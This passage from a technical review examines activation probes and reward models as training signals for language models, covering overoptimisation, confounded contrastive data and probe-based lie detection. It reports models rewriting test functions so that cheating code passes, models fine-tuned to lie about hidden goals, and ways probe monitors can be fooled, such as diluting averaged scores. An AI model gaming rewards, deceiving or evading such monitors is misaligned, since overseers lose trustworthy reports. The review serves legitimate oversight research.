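where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend. Once K is well above log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. Extra data raise this limit very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles log M, so the largest achievable gain rises by only about 41%.

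Part of this result is a proven upper bound that holds however one fits the scorer, but it does not strictly apply to probes. The proof assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. That assumption fails for probes, which work only because similar answers have similar activations.

Aouad and colleagues ran more informative experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score with clean labels, and 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so part of the improvement may come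 from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The researchers tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

### Using several scores

Several scorers might not all share the errors that a policy can exploit in one of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, after reproducing the rise and fall of the gold score. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. They then combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus λ times the variance.

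Suppose five proxies give answer A scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give answer B a score of 1.5. A has the higher average, 2 to 1.5, because of one proxy that may well be wrong. B scores higher under the minimum, 1.5 to 1, and under the variance rule with λ = 0.5, 1.5 to 0.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimisation, even when Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. The average did overoptimise with the flipped labels. Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which clearly reduced performance. The KL penalty was therefore more useful than Gao and colleagues had found, at least alongside an ensemble. However, Eisenstein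 and colleagues (2023), whom Aouad and colleagues cite, state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

This recipe does not carry over directly to linear probes. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has exactly one best solution, so five fits from different random starts would give the same probe. The difference of means involves no randomness. The probes in an ensemble would therefore have to use different examples or different layers. Averaging linear probes on the same layer provides no safeguard, since the average of several weighted sums is another weighted sum. If every set of examples has more compliments among the flattering answers, all the probes may reward the removal of compliments, and taking the minimum score will not reveal the mistake.

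Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem to scoring answers with a single number. Good answers have several qualities, such as accuracy, safety and style, and training on one number tends to improve whichever quality affects it most, at the expense of the others. Their scorer compares answers along three learned dimensions. They compute an advantage for each dimension, as in GRPO, and rescale the three to the same spread before adding them, so that no dimension dominates because its scores vary more.

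Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with this method had a length-corrected win rate of 56.51% against a reference model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another language model judges the answers. Training with GRPO and a single-number reward model of the same size gave 41.92%. The three-dimensional scorer alone does not explain the difference. When Umer and colleagues used it with two older training methods, it did worse than the single-number model on the same measure, scoring 39.45% against 42.55% with one method and 38.98% against 40.37% with the other. Win rates after training also can't show whether overoptimisation caused the gap. If the argument is right, it applies fully to a linear probe, which measures only one direction.

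### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known of the methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which also describes Q-Probe's selection rule. Solving that formula for the reward gives r(a) = β log(π(a)/p₀(a)) + β log Z. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between two answers' rewards. DPO therefore adjusts the policy so that β log(π/p₀), which serves as an implicit reward, predicts people's choices.

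Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation occurs even when there is no separate scorer to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, with seven strengths of the KL constraint. As the KL divergence grew, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred rose and then fell. With loose constraints, the best results often came after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) described this rise and fall as common for these methods.

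The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so this is limited evidence for their exact formula. The more important result is that a similar decline appears with a different training method and a different judge.

Rafailov and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the implicit reward, meaning how often it scored the preferred answer in a pair higher, with the quality of the policy. They found no clear relationship among models of the same size. This fits poorly with Gao and colleagues' tentative suggestion that a scorer's held-out loss predicts how well it withstands optimisation. It is another reason not to choose a reward by its accuracy alone.

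### When the score never measured the goal

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) found a large gap between proxy and true reward when they used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was correct. They separately recorded a true reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Over the second half of training, steps 240 to 476, the proxy averaged 1.02 while the true reward averaged 0.03.

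On 320 test questions, the reported rates imply that true reward fell from about 0.10 before training to 0.03 after it. The 0.03 figure understates the damage, because the starting model was close to guessing, and guessing and never answering both earn an average reward of about zero. Accuracy, which counts a missing answer as wrong, fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Nearly all of this drop came from missing answers, as the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

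Judging by the logs, the token limit may simply have cut off the answers. Responses grew until most of them filled the 256 tokens allowed, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet distinguish this from a learned tendency not to commit to an answer. A KL penalty was in place throughout but did not prevent the collapse.

The study's proxy measured surface features by design, so the result shows a score diverging from a goal rather than a probe failing. A probe is at least trained on labels for the behaviour it should measure. The result is still relevant to probes whose contrastive examples differ largely in style, because such probes could unintentionally become close to a hand-built style score.

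### Does a small readout leave less room for error?

If Prasad and colleagues' argument for small probes is right, a probe should be less exposed to these failures than a full reward model, because it has fewer ways to fit the same labels. The Q-Probe results are some evidence for this, although the comparison with a reward model was not quite like for like.

Whether a linear probe is "small" depends on how much data it is trained on. With activations of 4,096 entries, it can reproduce any labelling of 4,097 examples, even a random one, as long as the activations are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). With 1,000 examples, the labels alone do not determine the probe, because its weights can change in at least 3,096 independent directions without changing any example's score.

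The usual penalty on large weights resolves this by giving those directions a weight of zero, so the probe ignores any feature that did not vary among its examples. This partly supports the argument, since a policy cannot raise its score through features that the probe ignores. But if training leads to a new form of the behaviour that shows up only in those features, the probe will miss it.

A penalty on weights does not stop a classifier from relying on features that correlated with the behaviour. The flattery classifier in the two-feature example had only two weights and still relied mainly on compliments. Using even fewer parameters would not have helped, because compliments predicted the labels better than the behaviour did.

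Limited capacity may even encourage this kind of mistake. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone explained more of the implicit reward in their model of 1 billion parameters than in the larger ones, and more under a tight KL constraint than under a loose one. They hypothesise that models with little capacity rely more on simple features. Gao and colleagues' finding that small proxies overoptimise sooner is consistent with this. Neither result is about probes, however. A small network has poor features as well as few parameters, while a probe with 4,097 learned parameters can use the features of a network with billions.

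A fairer test would keep the network fixed and vary only the readout. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The method selects the 128 directions most characteristic of preferred answers and the 128 most characteristic of rejected ones. It multiplies the last token's activation by each direction, as a linear probe would, and passes the 256 results to a small neural network with 0.13 million parameters. The scorer is therefore not linear and is larger than a linear probe, but it is hundreds of times smaller than the trained part of the reward models it was compared with.

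They also trained a version that reads the whole activation. With Gemma-2-9B-it as the underlying model, this dense version was equally or slightly more accurate on held-out preferences:

| | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer accuracy, dense | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Scorer accuracy, 256 directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Policy after training, no scorer | 78.1% | 58.9% | 62.0% |
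| Policy after training, dense | 78.7% | 59.5% | 64.9% |
| Policy after training, 256 directions | 79.9% | 60.4% | 65.2% |

Yet the policy did slightly better on all three benchmarks when the restricted version had selected its training data. Liu and colleagues argue that this is because the labelled examples differ from the policy's answers, and the selected directions change less between the two. If so, restricting which features a scorer can use may matter more than how many parameters it has, and the benefit would not show up in held-out accuracy.

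The evidence for this is weak. The safety and red-teaming tests have 1,000 examples each, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the two versions. A version with 256 randomly chosen directions also reached accuracies of 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%, so most of the scorer's accuracy does not depend on finding meaningful directions. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on the random version, so we don't know whether the choice of directions matters in policy training.

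The optimisation pressure was also weak. In each of five rounds, the policy wrote pairs of answers, the scorer filtered out pairs in which the supposedly better answer scored lower, and DPO trained the policy on the rest. The policy was never directly rewarded for raising its score, so the experiment tests the scorer on new answers but not as a reward that a policy maximises.

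## Do probes fitted on constructed examples work on real prompts?

A probe used as a reward scores text that can be quite unlike its training examples. The prompts differ because researchers or language models invent most contrastive examples, while the policy answers prompts from an actual task. The answers differ too. In many examples, someone else wrote the answer, or the model wrote it because a prompt told it to lie. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answers and nobody asks it to cheat. (Text that the model wrote itself is called on-policy, and other text off-policy.) These two differences can make a probe unreliable before reinforcement learning starts. Training then changes the policy, and with it the activations that the probe may be reading, but this is a separate problem that depends on which model's activations the probe reads.

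### What else separates the two groups?

*When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) used pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with programming to fit a difference-of-means direction for shortcut-taking, then used that direction to discourage cheating in code. One pair is about a metric that counts closed support tickets. The first sentence continues "so I can maximize my score by closing without fixing", and the second "so I should fix the underlying problem properly".

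The sentences differ in willingness to take a shortcut, as intended, but the first also has "can" where the second has "should", mentions a score, and leaves out what the metric is for. All three shortcut pairs that Wu and Tang print as examples differ in the same ways, so a classifier that only detected the word "can" would sort all three correctly. Wu and Tang held back 20 of their 80 pairs to validate the direction, and it sorted all 20 correctly. But if the held-out pairs share this wording, the direction could have sorted them by wording rather than by willingness to take a shortcut.

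Crossing the two features exposes the problem. It takes two more sentences, one that takes the shortcut with "should" and one that does the honest work with "can". Suppose a probe gave the four sentences these (invented) scores:

| | "can" | "should" |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Does the honest work | 0.6 | −1.0 |

The original pair shows only the total gap of 3.0, between 2.0 and −1.0. The full table shows that the behaviour accounts for 1.4 of that gap and the wording for 1.6. Adding the crossed sentences to the training examples also removes the effect of the wording from the difference of means.

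*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to the format of answers. It introduced a dataset of 163,016 transcripts for training lie detectors, many of which end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". If liars always answered "Yes", a probe could just detect that word. So the dataset includes all four combinations of a true or false first answer with a true or false reply to the follow-up, which makes "Yes" a lie in some transcripts and the truth in others. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for length and the number of messages. When they used a model's own lies, they added text from elsewhere with both labels, so that a probe couldn't separate lies from truths by who wrote them.

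Topic is easier to control for. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) tested probes for harmful replies mostly on pairs of a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt. A probe that detects only the topic gets an AUROC of 0.5 on such pairs, which is chance level.

Instructions to lie cause a subtler confound. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear probe for deception on statements that followed a system prompt with an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The probe may therefore partly detect the instruction rather than the deception. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) discusses a further difficulty with role-play. A model playing a character may sincerely adopt the character's false belief, in which case its false statement isn't a lie and shouldn't be labelled as one.

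The labels used to fit a probe can describe something other than the behaviour it is meant to detect. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one version of a model on examples of cheating and another on ordinary instructions. They then fitted linear classifiers, on features from a sparse autoencoder, to tell which version had produced a text. The classifiers could use any difference that the two training sets produced, including differences unrelated to cheating. They still agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's verdicts on single answers. On versions that were fine-tuned with only 5% cheating data and were not used to fit the classifiers, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was between 0.76 and 0.91. But F1 depends on how common cheating is. If 90% of answers involve cheating, flagging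 every answer gives an F1 of 0.95.

### From sentences about shortcuts to cheating in code

Wu and Tang's direction was still useful despite the confounds in their pairs. They used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested it.

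Cheating developed in three phases, in all five random seeds for both models. In the first ten or so steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the new tests too. They then mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, now with a function that reported success whatever the program did. Wu and Tang attribute this return to a lack of reward from honest solutions. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to cheating, though Llama did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update, both models went back sooner.

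They fitted three directions, for shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated, each on 60 pairs of sentences. They used the last token's activation at 60% to 75% of the model's depth. The shortcut score rose along with the rate of cheating and stayed flat in runs without the loophole. Cheating programs also scored higher on it than other programs from the same run, which is better evidence than the rise over training because many things change during a run. The deception score rose only a little, and its values for cheating and other programs overlapped considerably. The score for awareness of being evaluated rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and hardly at all in Llama.

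Wu and Tang then put the shortcut score into the reward, a method they call advantage modification. For each answer, they compute z, the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds its group's average. They lower the reward r only when z is above zero, to r − αz in an additive version and to r(1 − ασ(z)) in a multiplicative one. GRPO then computes the advantages from the new rewards, and no gradient flows through the score.

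For comparison, they also tried removing the shortcut direction from the activations while the policy wrote its answers. The table gives the share of test problems on which each trained model cheated when it could, and the share it solved when it couldn't cheat:

| | Phi-4-mini cheated | Phi-4-mini solved | Llama cheated | Llama solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
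| Direction removed while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Trained without the loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Both penalties used α = 2, and the formulas suggest why the multiplicative one worked better. A successful cheat earns 3.5. If its shortcut score is one standard deviation above average (z = 1), the additive penalty reduces that to 1.5, still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. The multiplicative penalty reduces it to about −1.6. At α = 2, every answer with an above-average shortcut score loses its entire reward under the multiplicative penalty, because σ(z) is more than one half whenever z is positive. At α = 1, no answer loses its entire reward, and Phi-4-mini still cheated on 84.0% of problems.

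The same rule also removes the reward from correct programs that don't exploit the loophole but have an above-average score. This did no visible harm in runs without the loophole, where Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the multiplicative penalty and 15.2% without it.

Wu and Tang presumably took the score from the answers, although they describe reading it at the last token of the prompt. These models process text from left to right, so the activation at that token is the same for every answer to the prompt. If the score were read there, it would not vary within a group, z would be zero, and the penalty would have no effect, but the penalty clearly had one.

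The result covers two small models and one blatant form of cheating, and Llama still cheated on about one problem in seven. Wu and Tang chose α from results on Phi-4-mini and reused it for Llama, so Llama is the fairer test. They did not try a random direction or one fitted to a surface feature of the programs, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from a general concept of shortcuts. Cheating programs looked very different from honest ones, so a cruder signal might have worked as well.

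They also refitted the directions on the trained models and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original ones. This is reassuring about the third shift for the constructed sentences, but it doesn't establish that the scores of the policy's own programs stayed accurate.

### From constructed prompts to real ones

How well a probe works on new prompts depends heavily on the behaviour it is meant to detect. Checkervarty had four language models write training examples for three concepts: high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The probes read activations from Gemma-3-27B and weighted their token scores as attention probes do, so they were not strictly linear. Checkervarty tested them on 14 separate collections of conversations.

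The probes for instruction-following reached an average AUROC of only 0.71 when fitted on 590 examples written from a general description of the concept. The same kind of probe reached 0.98 when fitted on the test collections, so the activations contained the information and the low score was due to the examples.

Instructions can go unfollowed in many ways. The test collections included needless refusals, contradictions of a supplied source and embellished retellings, among others. Checkervarty fitted probes on one kind of example and tested them on the others:

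| | AUROC on other kinds, generated examples | AUROC on other kinds, real examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Examples of one kind of instruction failure barely help a probe recognise other kinds, and adding more of them doesn't make up for the missing kinds. Generated examples also made the probes look more general than they were for all three concepts. High stakes, the concept that transfers best, is the least useful for choosing between replies to one prompt because it is a property of the situation rather than the reply.

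Kramár and colleagues tested probes for Gemini under conditions closer to deployment, though their probes scored users' requests rather than the model's answers. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They were trained on short prompts and conversations, and the tests included prompts with large amounts of code around the request. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones.

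Averaging scores over the whole prompt explains most of the linear probe's failure to detect attacks in long prompts. Suppose an attack takes up 500 tokens that score 8 each, and all other tokens score −2. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −1.994, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. When Kramár and colleagues replaced the overall average with the highest value of a moving average, the linear probe missed only 1.73% of attacks in long prompts, but it flagged 13.55% of ordinary long prompts, up from 0.5%. The attention-based probe that they selected for further tests did better on balance. It missed 3.03% of the attacks and flagged 1.23% of the ordinary prompts, even though its training data contained no long prompts.

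A reward based on an average has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If a 200-token answer has 100 tokens of cheating that score 0.9 each and 100 other tokens that score 0.1 each, the penalty is 0.5. Adding 800 harmless tokens that also score 0.1 lowers the penalty to 0.18 without removing any of the cheating.

### Text that the policy wrote itself

Off-policy examples are convenient because one labelled dataset can be used for every model. Whether they are good enough depends on the behaviour. Kirch and colleagues (2026), whose results Checkervarty summarises, found that how examples are generated matters most for behaviours, such as cheating and deception, that are defined by the intent of a response rather than its surface form.

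The most evidence comes from lie detection, and much of it is discouraging. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench, a collection of lies including some told on instruction and some told by models fine-tuned to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that activation probes had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings.

Wrong labels may explain some of those failures. One part of Liars' Bench labels a model's incorrect answer a lie if the question was framed as harmful and the model answers it correctly in harmless contexts. Cooney and colleagues had another model check these labels for Llama-3.3-70B's answers, and it disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. If all the disputed labels were wrong, a perfect lie detector would have a balanced accuracy of only about 0.77.

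To get more reliable labels, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something and deny it when asked. One assumes that the user is a woman but claims not to know the user's gender. They kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. They then fitted lie detectors on instructed lies separately for each fine-tuned model, so the activations for fitting and testing came from the same model and only the kind of lying changed. One detector followed the recipe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The other used the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer when asked whether it had just lied. In both cases the classifier was a difference of means, a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did best on validation data.

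| | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill recipe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up question | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The two detectors seem to fail for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues also instructed an ordinary model, without fine-tuning it, to hide the user's gender. The first detector did badly on this model too, with an AUROC of 0.68, so this kind of lie was already unlike its training examples. The follow-up detector kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the instructed model and lost accuracy only on the fine-tuned models.

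Hollinsworth and colleagues report much more encouraging results. For almost all the models they probed, they trained only on off-policy transcripts. Yet their probes worked on transcripts of the models acting as agents with tools, sometimes under instructions to pursue a secret side task. The best probe recognised steps towards that task with an AUROC of 0.987. Earlier steps in the same runs were labelled innocent, so a probe that only detected the secret instruction would have wrongly flagged them too. Performance was still improving at the full 153,000 training examples.

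The linear probe averaged logistic regressions on several layers. On the larger models it usually scored within 0.05 of the non-linear probes, but on Kimi K3 it scored only 0.89, compared with 0.98 for probes that combined many tokens and layers. The agents wrote their own text in these tests, but they had been told to misbehave.

Some models developed in China make false statements about politically sensitive subjects without any such instruction. In a further test on these models, every probe, including the linear one, separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. However, the truthful and false answers could come from different questions, so the probes may have separated them partly by subject matter.

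Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a non-linear probe on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five models and 0.63 for the worst. This suggests that broader training data can prevent much of the failure that Cooney and colleagues found. But comparing the probabilities the model gave to the confessing and denying replies worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

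### Why the ranking can survive when the threshold fails

Cooney and colleagues found that the first detector's balanced accuracy fell much further than its AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves it unchanged. The same shift can lower balanced accuracy by moving scores across a fixed threshold.

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 for honest answers, mean 3 for lies, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The AUROC is 0.98, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest answers and 75% of lies. Suppose a new kind of prompt lowers every score by 2. The AUROC is still 0.98, but the threshold flags only 9% of lies. If the new prompts raise every score by 2 instead, the threshold flags 37% of honest answers.

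Real shifts usually damage both the ranking and the fit of the threshold. If the scores in each group are normal with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. On that assumption, about half of the first detector's fall from 0.85 to 0.52 came from worse ranking, and the rest came from a threshold that no longer fitted. Cooney and colleagues had set that threshold so that 1% of ordinary answers to unrelated instructions would be classified as lies.

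Small details of calibration can affect a probe's measured performance as much as a new dataset can. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies in a role-playing test at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although each answer's score was the average over its tokens. With the threshold set on averages, recall fell to 73.2%, even though the probe and its ranking of the answers were unchanged.

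If training subtracts the probe's score from the reward, a uniform shift in scores cancels within each GRPO group. The shift matters if training instead applies a fixed penalty above a threshold. If the threshold is too high or too low, all or none of the answers in a group may be penalised, in which case the penalty has no effect.

### Why the ranking must hold within a prompt

AUROC usually compares answers to different prompts, while GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. Suppose half the prompts are hard problems, where the policy cheats in 90% of its answers, and half are easy ones, where it cheats in 10%. A probe that detects only difficulty scores every answer to a hard problem above every answer to an easy one, but its scores are random within each difficulty level. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all answers but 0.5 among answers to the same problem.

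Hollinsworth and colleagues ran one test close to what GRPO needs. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and sampled up to 16 answers to each to get an honest and a dishonest answer to the same prompt. The linear probe did consistently worse on this test than the non-linear probes that read many tokens and layers.

The size of the score differences also matters, and AUROC doesn't measure it. Suppose cheating raises the task reward by 3, and training subtracts five times the probe's score. If cheating answers score 0.8 higher than honest ones, as they might on the constructed examples, the added penalty is 4, which exceeds the gain. If the gap shrinks to 0.1 on the policy's own answers, the added penalty is only 0.5 and cheating increases the total reward, even if the AUROC is the same in both cases. Dividing the scores by the group's standard deviation,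 as Wu and Tang do, makes the penalty independent of the size of the gap, but it also magnifies meaningless differences in groups with no cheating answers.

### Checks before using a probe as a reward

Some checks don't require answers from the policy. A developer can list the forms the behaviour might take, fit the probe on one and test it on the rest, as Checkervarty did, preferably with at least some real examples. Crossed pairs will show how much of the score comes from wording or format. The developer can also fit one classifier on length alone and another on word counts alone. If either separates the groups nearly as well as the probe does, the examples need more work.

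The most informative check tests the probe on the starting policy's answers to the training prompts. The developer samples several answers to each prompt, labels them as honest or cheating, and computes the AUROC separately for each prompt that has both kinds. Averaging these values keeps differences between prompts from affecting the result. The same sample gives the typical gap in score between a cheating and an honest answer, which determines how large the penalty must be. It also shows whether the probe's score changes with answer length when the behaviour stays the same.

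A developer who plans to use a threshold should set it on the policy's own honest answers, combining token scores the same way as in training, and then measure recall on different answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their 1% thresholds on the same steps they used to measure recall, so their recall figures do not show how well a threshold chosen in advance would have worked.

Real examples of rare behaviours are hard to collect. If the starting policy cheats in one answer out of a thousand, a group of 16 answers contains a cheating one less than 2% of the time. A trial run without the probe may supply more examples, since cheating that earns reward should become more common. The checks also need repeating on answers from later in training, because Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked once the policy was training against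 it.

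## Where has training on a probe's score improved behaviour?

Training on a probe's score has led one model to make fewer false claims and stopped another from cheating. Both results come from Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting neural networks. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth's November 2026 article in TIME, reports that Goodfire rents these tools to other AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in such results. However, the researchers in both experiments measured the behaviour separately from the probe's score, so they would have detected a policy that had only learned to score well.

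Training models on internal features began slightly before these two studies. Fel and colleagues list Wehner and Fritz (2025), who worked on toxic language, among those who had already done it.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model with 12 billion parameters, to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. They had a stronger model look up a large set of claims on the web once, then fitted probes to predict its verdicts, because looking up every claim during training would have been slow and expensive.

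Gemma wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out every checkable claim in the answers and looked each one up twice. If the two verdicts disagreed, the claim counted as undecided. Of about 5 million claims, Gemini found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and the rest were undecided.

The researchers then told Gemma that an unsupported claim might be wrong and asked it to maintain, correct or retract the claim. Gemma maintained 39% of the unsupported claims, and Gemini judged only 15% of its attempted corrections successful. Retractions succeeded 69% of the time, since they don't require the right answer, but Gemma retracted only 13% of the claims.

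Four probes learned to reproduce Gemini's verdicts, and none is linear. The first, a small transformer, marks where each claim starts and ends. The other three are attention-based and predict, respectively, whether a claim is false, whether a correction succeeds, and whether a retraction succeeds. During training, all four read activations from a frozen copy of Gemma.

Each round of training then works as follows:

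1. The policy answers a batch of questions.
2. The frozen copy processes the answers, and the first two probes flag claims that they rate at least 70% likely to be false.
3. The policy writes 32 interventions for each flagged claim. An intervention is a short passage that maintains, corrects or retracts the claim.
4. The frozen copy, prompted as a judge, screens out interventions that are illegible or vague. The correction or retraction probe scores the rest.
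5. The update compares each intervention's reward with the average for the same claim, as GRPO does.

Since retracting is easier than correcting, a policy could earn a high reward by retracting everything. Prasad and colleagues therefore reward retractions less. The reward for a retraction is 0.65(p − λ), where p is the retraction probe's score and p − λ is kept between 0.1 and 0.95. After each round, λ changes by 0.2(q − 0.4), where q is the share of retractions among the corrections and retractions. If q is 90%, λ rises by 0.1, which lowers the reward for retracting in the next round.

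This adjustment made a large difference. After 60 updates, the policy correctly retracted about 50% of the false claims that the probes had caught, but replaced fewer than 3% with correct ones. After 360 updates, it retracted 36% and replaced 17%, so the total stayed at a little over half. The final behaviour therefore depended on how the researchers rewarded the two actions as well as on the probes' accuracy.

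### What the 58% consists of

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer false claims on 999 test questions for the trained policy and the probes working together. The probes check the answer as the policy writes it. When they flag a claim, the policy writes 32 interventions, and a majority vote decides whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim. The highest-scoring intervention of the winning kind goes into the answer, and the policy continues writing from there.

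The published results for three training runs show how each part contributes (on average, and counting as false whatever Gemini found unsupported):

| | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original 17.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained policy with interventions inserted | 9.6 | a further 35% |
| The same, not counting resolved claims | 7.4 | a further 13% |

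Someone who used the trained policy without the probes would get only the first 10%. The policy's ordinary writing became somewhat more accurate even though the reward scored only interventions, never the original answers. It made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the gain did not come from saying less. Most of the improvement came in the first 300 updates, after which it levelled off.

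The 35% comes from the effect of an intervention on the text that follows it. A model that has just corrected a date is less likely to build further claims on the wrong one, and it may also become more careful in general. Much of this effect requires no training. Prasad and colleagues report that inserting the untrained model's own interventions reduced false claims by 24.9%. With resolved claims included, the published results imply a total reduction of about 31% for the untrained model with the probes, which training raised to 58%.

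A small part of the 35% comes from answers containing fewer claims, 59.1 with interventions inserted instead of 63.4. At the same error rate, 63.4 claims would have included 10.3 false ones rather than 9.6. The interventions also derailed the text in about 3% of answers. In one answer about a real US Supreme Court case, the policy first made a good correction, then wrote that it had never heard of the case and retracted everything it wrote about the case after that.

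The last 13% is a net figure. Per answer, the policy resolved about 3.1 false claims, but it also altered or withdrew 0.9 true claims that the probes had flagged by mistake. Before training, Gemma left 37% of such true claims alone, whereas the trained policy left none. The policy probably learned to treat every flagged claim as false because the reward rules give nothing for maintaining a claim. That is a fault in the reward, not in the probes, and the 58% already accounts for the damage to true claims.

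Choosing among 32 interventions adds surprisingly little. The published results give a total reduction of about 57% with only one intervention per flagged claim.

### How independent was the grader?

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the data for the probes and also graded the final answers, so it corresponds to the "gold" model in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and the probes correspond to the proxy. After 360 updates and about 11.8 million scored interventions, the policy was still much better than the starting model by Gemini's grading, and the success rate of the policy's corrections was still rising. Training had evidently not reached the point at which a higher probe score makes the true outcome worse.

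This comparison cannot reveal mistakes that Gemini and the probes share. If Gemini tends to mark obscure but true facts as unsupported, the probes will learn to do the same, the policy will learn to withdraw those facts, and Gemini will count this as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 verdicts and grades by hand, but don't report how many they agreed with.

The researchers also tested the reward probes without any training, by using them to choose among samples from the starting model. The share of probe-caught false claims that the model resolved rose throughout, from 17% with one sample to 34% with 256. Choosing by Gemma's own written ratings of the same interventions, from 1 to 10, reached only 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on these written ratings made the policy hallucinate more, but the researchers did not repeat that run with their final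 method. The probes therefore rated interventions better than the model whose activations they read, at least when the model had to state its rating in text.

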